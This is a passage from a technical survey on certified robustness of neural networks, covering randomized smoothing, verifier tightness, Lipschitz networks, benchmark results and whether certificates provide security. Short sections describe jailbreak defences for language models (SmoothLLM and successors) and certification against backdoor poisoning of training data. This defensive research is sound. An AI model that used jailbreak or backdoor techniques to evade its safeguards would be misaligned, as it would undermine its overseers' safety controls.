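r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

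The radius r is the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone, because for any change larger than r, some network has the same vote shares on the original image but a different answer on the altered one.

If the earlier scores of 0.8 and 0.1 are vote shares under Gaussian noise, PixelDP's rule gives a radius of at most 0.36σ, with ε at about 0.9 and δ at about 0.056. The new proof from Cohen and colleagues gives 1.06σ, almost three times as large, because Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28 in their formula. In practice, their procedure assumes that all the remaining votes could go to the runner-up, which raises p_B to 0.2 and reduces the radius to 0.84σ. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) recounts that an intermediate proof, based on another measure of the difference between distributions, had given a radius between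 PixelDP's and theirs.

Cohen and colleagues also certified larger radii on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, they reached 67% accuracy on unaltered images and 49% certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 0.5. PixelDP's network for bound 0.1 used noise of almost the same standard deviation and had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but could certify nothing beyond a radius of 0.14. The networks differed, as did where the noise was added, but PixelDP's loose proof probably caused much of the gap between its certificates and its results under attack. Larger radii still required more noise, and at radius 3.0 the best certified accuracy was 12%, from a network with 44% accuracy on unaltered images.

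The sampling required more computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 draws per image at 99.9% confidence, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The number of draws also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the true share could be slightly below 100%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Predicting without a certificate took 100 draws and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close.

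### Why the ∞-norm is difficult

An attacker who changes each of d pixel values by r changes the image by r·√d in the 2-norm. A certificate with 2-norm radius R therefore guarantees an ∞-norm radius of only R/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. A 2-norm radius of 0.5 then guarantees an ∞-norm radius of only 0.0013, about a third of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

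Even on small images, converting PixelDP's 2-norm guarantee to the ∞-norm weakens it considerably. Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP with a certified defence that builds robustness into training by optimization. That defence certified 91.6% of MNIST images at an ∞-norm radius of 0.1, for which PixelDP would have needed a 2-norm radius of 2.8. PixelDP reached the same certified accuracy only at a 2-norm radius of 0.19.

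Changing the type of noise doesn't solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a broad class of distributions that treat every pixel alike, the largest certifiable ∞-norm radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise is already within a constant factor of the best choice. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise.

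Higher resolution can help somewhat. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height can allow twice as much noise, since averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The 2-norm radius and √d then both double, so the ∞-norm radius stays the same. But this works only if the extra pixels repeat information already in the smaller image.

The proofs also don't rule out methods that collect more information. One such method, double sampling, also measures the network's answers under a second noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a proof that double sampling can certify a 2-norm radius that grows with √d, which would offset the loss.

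### The return to differential privacy

Lecuyer returned to differential privacy with a different aim, letting a defence adapt to each image. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, uses a newer version called f-differential privacy. This version replaces the two numbers ε and δ with a curve that describes how well anyone could tell two inputs apart from the noisy output. It recovers the exact radius from Cohen and colleagues, so the weakness of PixelDP's proof came from how it summarised the noise, not from the link to privacy.

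Differential privacy also has rules for combining several noisy steps, even when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues use two steps, the first of which takes a noisy copy of the image and produces a mask that dims the irrelevant parts. The second step uses the masked image with fresh noise added. An ∞-norm attacker has less influence over a masked image, so the second step needs less noise for the same guarantee.

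The gain depends on how much of the image the mask can remove. For detecting whether a face's mouth is open, certified accuracy at an ∞-norm radius of 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, it rose only from 48.9% to 50.5% at a radius of 0.001. That radius is too small to include any other image with 256 brightness levels. The time to certify a CIFAR-10 image rose from 12 to 26 seconds.

A diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures, can also reduce the damage from noise by removing it before classification. The certificate still holds because the proof doesn't depend on what happens after the noise is added. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, again including Lecuyer, tested this on 250 ImageNet images in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). At σ = 1.0, an existing one-step denoiser followed by a strong classifier was right on 69.6%, compared with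 44% for the 2019 network at the same noise level. Some of that improvement comes from the better classifier.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues' method guides the denoising towards the original image and uses differential privacy to account for what each step reveals about that image. At σ = 2.0, it raised the share of images with a correct and statistically confirmed label from 26.8% to 32.0%, or 13 more images. They write that smoothing still certifies predictions only against small attacks and lowers ordinary accuracy.

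Certification also still requires heavy sampling, usually tens of thousands of noisy runs per input, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities, which reduces computation nearly tenfold, and up to 494-fold on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

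*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also uses differential privacy to extend smoothing beyond altered test images. It applies f-differential privacy to training and prediction together, to certify a model against an attacker who can tamper with both the training data and the input.

### Smoothing for language models

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, since adding 0.1 to a word means nothing. SmoothLLM, which Robey describes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on an exact string of characters, so random edits tend to break them.

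SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than the one for images because it assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. The theorem from Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the network or the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces SmoothLLM's assumption with a probability of failure estimated from data. This is more realistic, but the certificate still depends on how the attack behaves, and a jailbreak that works by persuasion may survive many small edits.

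*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) deletes random pieces of the user's text instead of altering characters. It leaves the system's instructions intact because the application would not work properly without them.

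## The 2023 systematization: certificates compared with each other and with attacks

By 2022, researchers had published dozens of ways to certify a network. They often tested them on different networks, norms and radii, so a higher certified accuracy could come from a better proof, a better-trained network or an easier test. The SoK by Li and colleagues classifies the methods, runs more than 20 of them in one toolbox and lists the best published results as of August 2022.

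### A classification of verifiers

Li and colleagues classify verifiers first by whether they are complete, then by whether their certificates are deterministic or probabilistic, then by the type of network they accept, and finally by technique. The complete verifiers were all designed for ReLU networks, and the probabilistic ones all work on smoothed networks such as PixelDP's.

The SoK also ranks incomplete verifiers by tightness, meaning how close their bounds come to the true worst case. Ordinary and smoothed networks have separate rankings, because a certificate for a smoothed network doesn't cover the underlying network without its noise. The last column below gives the largest image collection on which anyone had certified predictions at a radius of at least 1/255. (Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.)

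| Network | Technique, from loosest to tightest | Largest collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | General bounds on the network's sensitivity | Tiny ImageNet |
| Ordinary | Intervals (the boxes in AI2) | Tiny ImageNet |
| Ordinary | Zonotopes | Tiny ImageNet |
| Ordinary | One upper and one lower linear bound per neuron (DeepPoly) | Tiny ImageNet |
| Ordinary | Linear programming | CIFAR-10 |
| Ordinary | Semidefinite programming, a slower form of optimization | CIFAR-10 |
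| Ordinary | Linear bounds on several variables jointly | CIFAR-10 |
| Smoothed | Differential privacy (PixelDP) | ImageNet |
| Smoothed | Other measures of how far two distributions differ | ImageNet |
| Smoothed | Exact bound from vote shares (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet |
| Smoothed | Vote shares and their gradients | ImageNet |

Zonotopes are near the loose end of the first ranking. The SoK's tables list AI2 separately, among the complete verifiers that split a problem into cases. But AI2 joins its cases back together, so it is not complete by the SoK's definition.

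PixelDP's proof is the loosest in the second ranking. In the benchmark, with the same network design, training method and Laplace noise, its differential-privacy bound certified 20.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a 1-norm radius of 1.0, while the exact bound certified 39.6%. Changing the noise from Laplace to uniform raised the exact bound's result to 56.6%, so the choice of noise mattered almost as much as the proof. In the 2-norm with Gaussian noise, the differential-privacy bound certified 34.2% at a radius of 0.25 and 2.2% at a radius of 1.0, while the exact bound certified 68.8% and 25.4%.

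Li and colleagues argue that all these verifiers work on an abstraction of the network, a simplified description that covers everything the network might do. In AI2 the abstraction is a shape around the possible outputs, and in randomized smoothing a few vote shares. A more detailed abstraction can prove more, but it takes longer to compute.

### Why tight proofs are slow

Exact verification is slow because it is NP-complete. An adversarial example is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take exponential time to find. The difficulty comes from what Li and colleagues call unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the radius. Once a verifier fixes the sign of every unstable ReLU's input, the network becomes a linear function and its worst case is easy to compute. But 100 unstable ReLUs can have up to 2^100 combinations of signs, or about 10^30.

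Branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN avoid most of these cases by splitting on a ReLU only when a quick bound is inconclusive. According to Li and colleagues, such verifiers could handle about 100,000 neurons within several minutes if the network had been trained to be easy to certify. For other networks, the limit was about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers.

Approximate verification is also hard in theory. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time verifier can always certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would.

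Many fast verifiers also face a limit called the convex barrier. Suppose an unstable ReLU has an input x between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the bent line of the ReLU. Linear programming can find the worst case allowed by all the triangles together. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately in this way, including DeepPoly and zonotopes, can do better. The result is still usually loose, with certified radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those from complete verification. Linear programming is also slow, taking hours or days per image on a typical CIFAR-10 network.

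A verifier can get past this barrier by considering several variables together. For example, if a ReLU receives x + y, where x and y each range from −1 to 1, the sum ranges from −2 to 2 and the triangle gives z ≤ 1 + (x + y)/2. At x = 1 and y = −1, this allows z to reach 1, although the true value is 0. Using x and y separately, not just their sum, gives two tighter limits, z ≤ 1 + x and z ≤ 1 + y, and the second forces z to 0 at that point. But a complete set of such limits can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so practical verifiers use only some of them.

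### Training a network for its verifier

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier through robust training, as DiffAI does.

Li and colleagues tested the effect on seven network designs of increasing size. They trained each design once with adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP, a robust training method based on interval and linear bounds. Each verifier then had 60 seconds per image to certify 100 CIFAR-10 images at an ∞-norm radius of 8/255. The results for the smallest and largest designs were:

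| Neurons | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Best certified accuracy | Certified with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Adversarial | 33% | 22% | 19% | 0% |
| 50 | CROWN-IBP | 31% | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| About 200,000 | Adversarial | 66% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| About 200,000 | CROWN-IBP | 46% | 31% | 28% | 28% |

No verifier certified any image for the large adversarially trained network, even though that network did better under attack than its CROWN-IBP counterpart. Intervals, among the loosest methods in the ranking, gave the best result on the large CROWN-IBP network. Several tighter verifiers were too slow or still too loose to certify anything on it.

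A network trained for one verifier usually does badly with another, because each verifier depends on a different property and training for one property doesn't necessarily produce the others. Linear relaxations work best when few ReLUs are unstable. Randomized smoothing needs a network that classifies noisy images correctly, and such a network may still have many unstable ReLUs. Sensitivity bounds need scores that change slowly as the image changes.

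Tighter bounds don't necessarily make better training objectives. Networks trained with interval bounds often reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter relaxations. One explanation is that the tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes training harder.

Recent methods train networks using both interval bounds and attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a teacher network adversarially, then trained a student network of the same design to match the teacher's scores, even on attacked images, while keeping the student's interval bounds tight. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher had 41.99% accuracy under attack, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The student had 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% certified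 accuracy. On unaltered images, the student's accuracy was 53.69% and the teacher's was 73.55%.

### The 2022 leaderboard and later results

In August 2022, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ∞-norm radius of 8/255 was 40.06%. The best defended networks kept more than 65% accuracy under strong attacks, and ordinary networks classified over 90% of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 30.4% at a 2-norm radius of 2.0. PixelDP was still on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at a 1-norm radius of 1.0, where its certified accuracy was 18% and the best was 63.07%.

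The 40.06% came from a network with an unusual type of neuron. Each neuron computes the ∞-norm distance between its inputs and a stored list of numbers, rather than a weighted sum, then adds a constant. If no input moves by more than r, the neuron's output can't move by more than r either. This holds in every layer, so each final score moves by at most r. If the top score leads the runner-up by more than 2r, the prediction is certified, and checking this takes a single run of the network.

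This is a Lipschitz method, named after the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the wider field, describes networks that keep this constant at 1 by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and by replacing ReLU with an operation that sorts values within small groups.

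Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely risen since the leaderboard. SortNet, another Lipschitz network, reached 41.78% in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), with extra training images from a diffusion model. The comparison by Melis and colleagues lists it at 40.39% without those images, ahead of all the ReLU networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz methods as the clear leaders at this radius.

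Meanwhile, the best accuracy under attack has risen to 75.28%, as Bunzel reports. The gap between the two records has therefore grown from about 25 to 33.5 percentage points.

More data helps both kinds of defence, but the gains require a great deal of data and computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a ten-year review of Lipschitz methods, describes an adversarially trained network with 74% accuracy under attack that used 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. According to a formula fitted to such results, reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around 10^30 operations. The review also cites a measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

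Progress on ImageNet has been clearer. The SoK found that only randomized smoothing could certify predictions at that scale, but this is no longer true. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters that give deterministic certificates on ImageNet. These networks improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to eight percentage points at a 2-norm radius of 1.

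Researchers still use the SoK's leaderboard as a reference. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that beats the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries at three radii. On ImageNet, it trails only methods that use diffusion models, and it runs 9 to 12 times faster than those.

### Explaining the gap

The records of 41.78% and 75.28% belong to different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. The gap could come from lower actual robustness in the certified network, loose proofs for the attacked network, weak attacks on it, or some combination of these.

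Networks trained to be certified would gain little from better proofs. The student network of Melis and colleagues had a certified accuracy only 0.85 points below its accuracy under attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists an interval-trained network with 35.4% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.1 points.

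Adversarially trained networks have the opposite problem. As far as its certificates show, the teacher network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between zero and 41.99%.

On small and medium networks, complete verifiers can settle many such cases. Li and colleagues report that certificates and strong attacks rank uncertified defences in the same order on these networks. This supports using attacks to compare defences, but it doesn't establish that the rankings agree on larger networks, where nobody can check.

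Verifiers are getting better at certifying networks that were not trained for verification. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports more than three times the certified accuracy of two leading branch-and-bound verifiers on two such CIFAR-10 networks, for input changes measured in the 2-norm.

In principle, a network could be accurate, robust and easy to certify. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe a theorem for data in which images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For such data, some function classifies every image correctly, and a simple Lipschitz check gives each image's exact distance from the nearest change of label. They acknowledge that the function's existence doesn't make it easy to learn. Approximating it with an ordinary ReLU-type network takes more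 capacity than robustness alone would require.

### Certificates against other attacks

Certificates now cover more than small pixel changes. Li and colleagues explain that a verifier can handle rotations by dividing the range of angles into tiny intervals and bounding how much the image changes within each. Other methods certify against patch attacks, in which an attacker can change one region of the image arbitrarily.

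Some methods deal with attacks on the training data. RAB, by Weber, Xu and colleagues, appeared at the 2023 symposium alongside the SoK. It extends the reasoning behind randomized smoothing to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with training examples so that a hidden trigger later changes the model's predictions.

### Whether a certificate provides security

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They mainly object that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already altered the image. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign by 0.5, and the model labels the result as a speed limit sign with a certified radius of 0.2. The certificate is valid because no further change of up to 0.2 alters the label, but the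 label is wrong.

The 2023 systematization gives the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every image the same label with the same high score. This classifier certifies every image but is useless. The paper also warns that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because they show where not to search for adversarial examples.

Another concern is that a certificate in one norm may not cover attacks measured in another. One network listed in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* has 81.6% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 42.5% certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. Under an ∞-norm attack of 8/255, its accuracy falls to 21.0%. That attack can reach a 2-norm of about 1.74, so the drop doesn't contradict the certificates. But a user who knew only that the network was "certified" might expect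 it to do better.

Mangal and colleagues gave the best reply to the main objection two years earlier. A system can accept only images whose certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's limit. If an image passes, the original must lie within its certified radius and therefore has the same label. In the stop sign example, if the attacker can make changes of up to 0.5, the system would refuse the image with a certified radius of 0.2. The system still can't detect whether somebody altered an image that passes, but no alteration within the limit can have changed the label.

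Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy is useful without this check. If the true label never changes within the radius, certified accuracy on unaltered images is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within that radius. The bound holds for the whole population of images, and a test set gives an estimate of it. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so the classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10% on ten equally common classes.

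These replies answer the main objection only for attackers who stay within the limit, and they don't make the label on the original image correct. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates keep predictions constant against such attackers. They respond to the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that the word "guarantee" can lead users to neglect other precautions, but they offer no direct evidence that certificates have had this effect.

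Refusing uncertified images also has practical drawbacks. Mangal and colleagues consider randomized smoothing and most other methods too slow for checking every input, so they favour Lipschitz networks. They note that an attacker could exploit the check by making the system refuse useful images.

The check refuses many unaltered images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with SortNet's certified radii. The check caught every attacked image but refused 22% of unaltered images at an attack limit of 0.1 and 59% at 0.3. A tighter test in the same study still caught every attacked image and reduced those figures to 10.5% and 31.5%.
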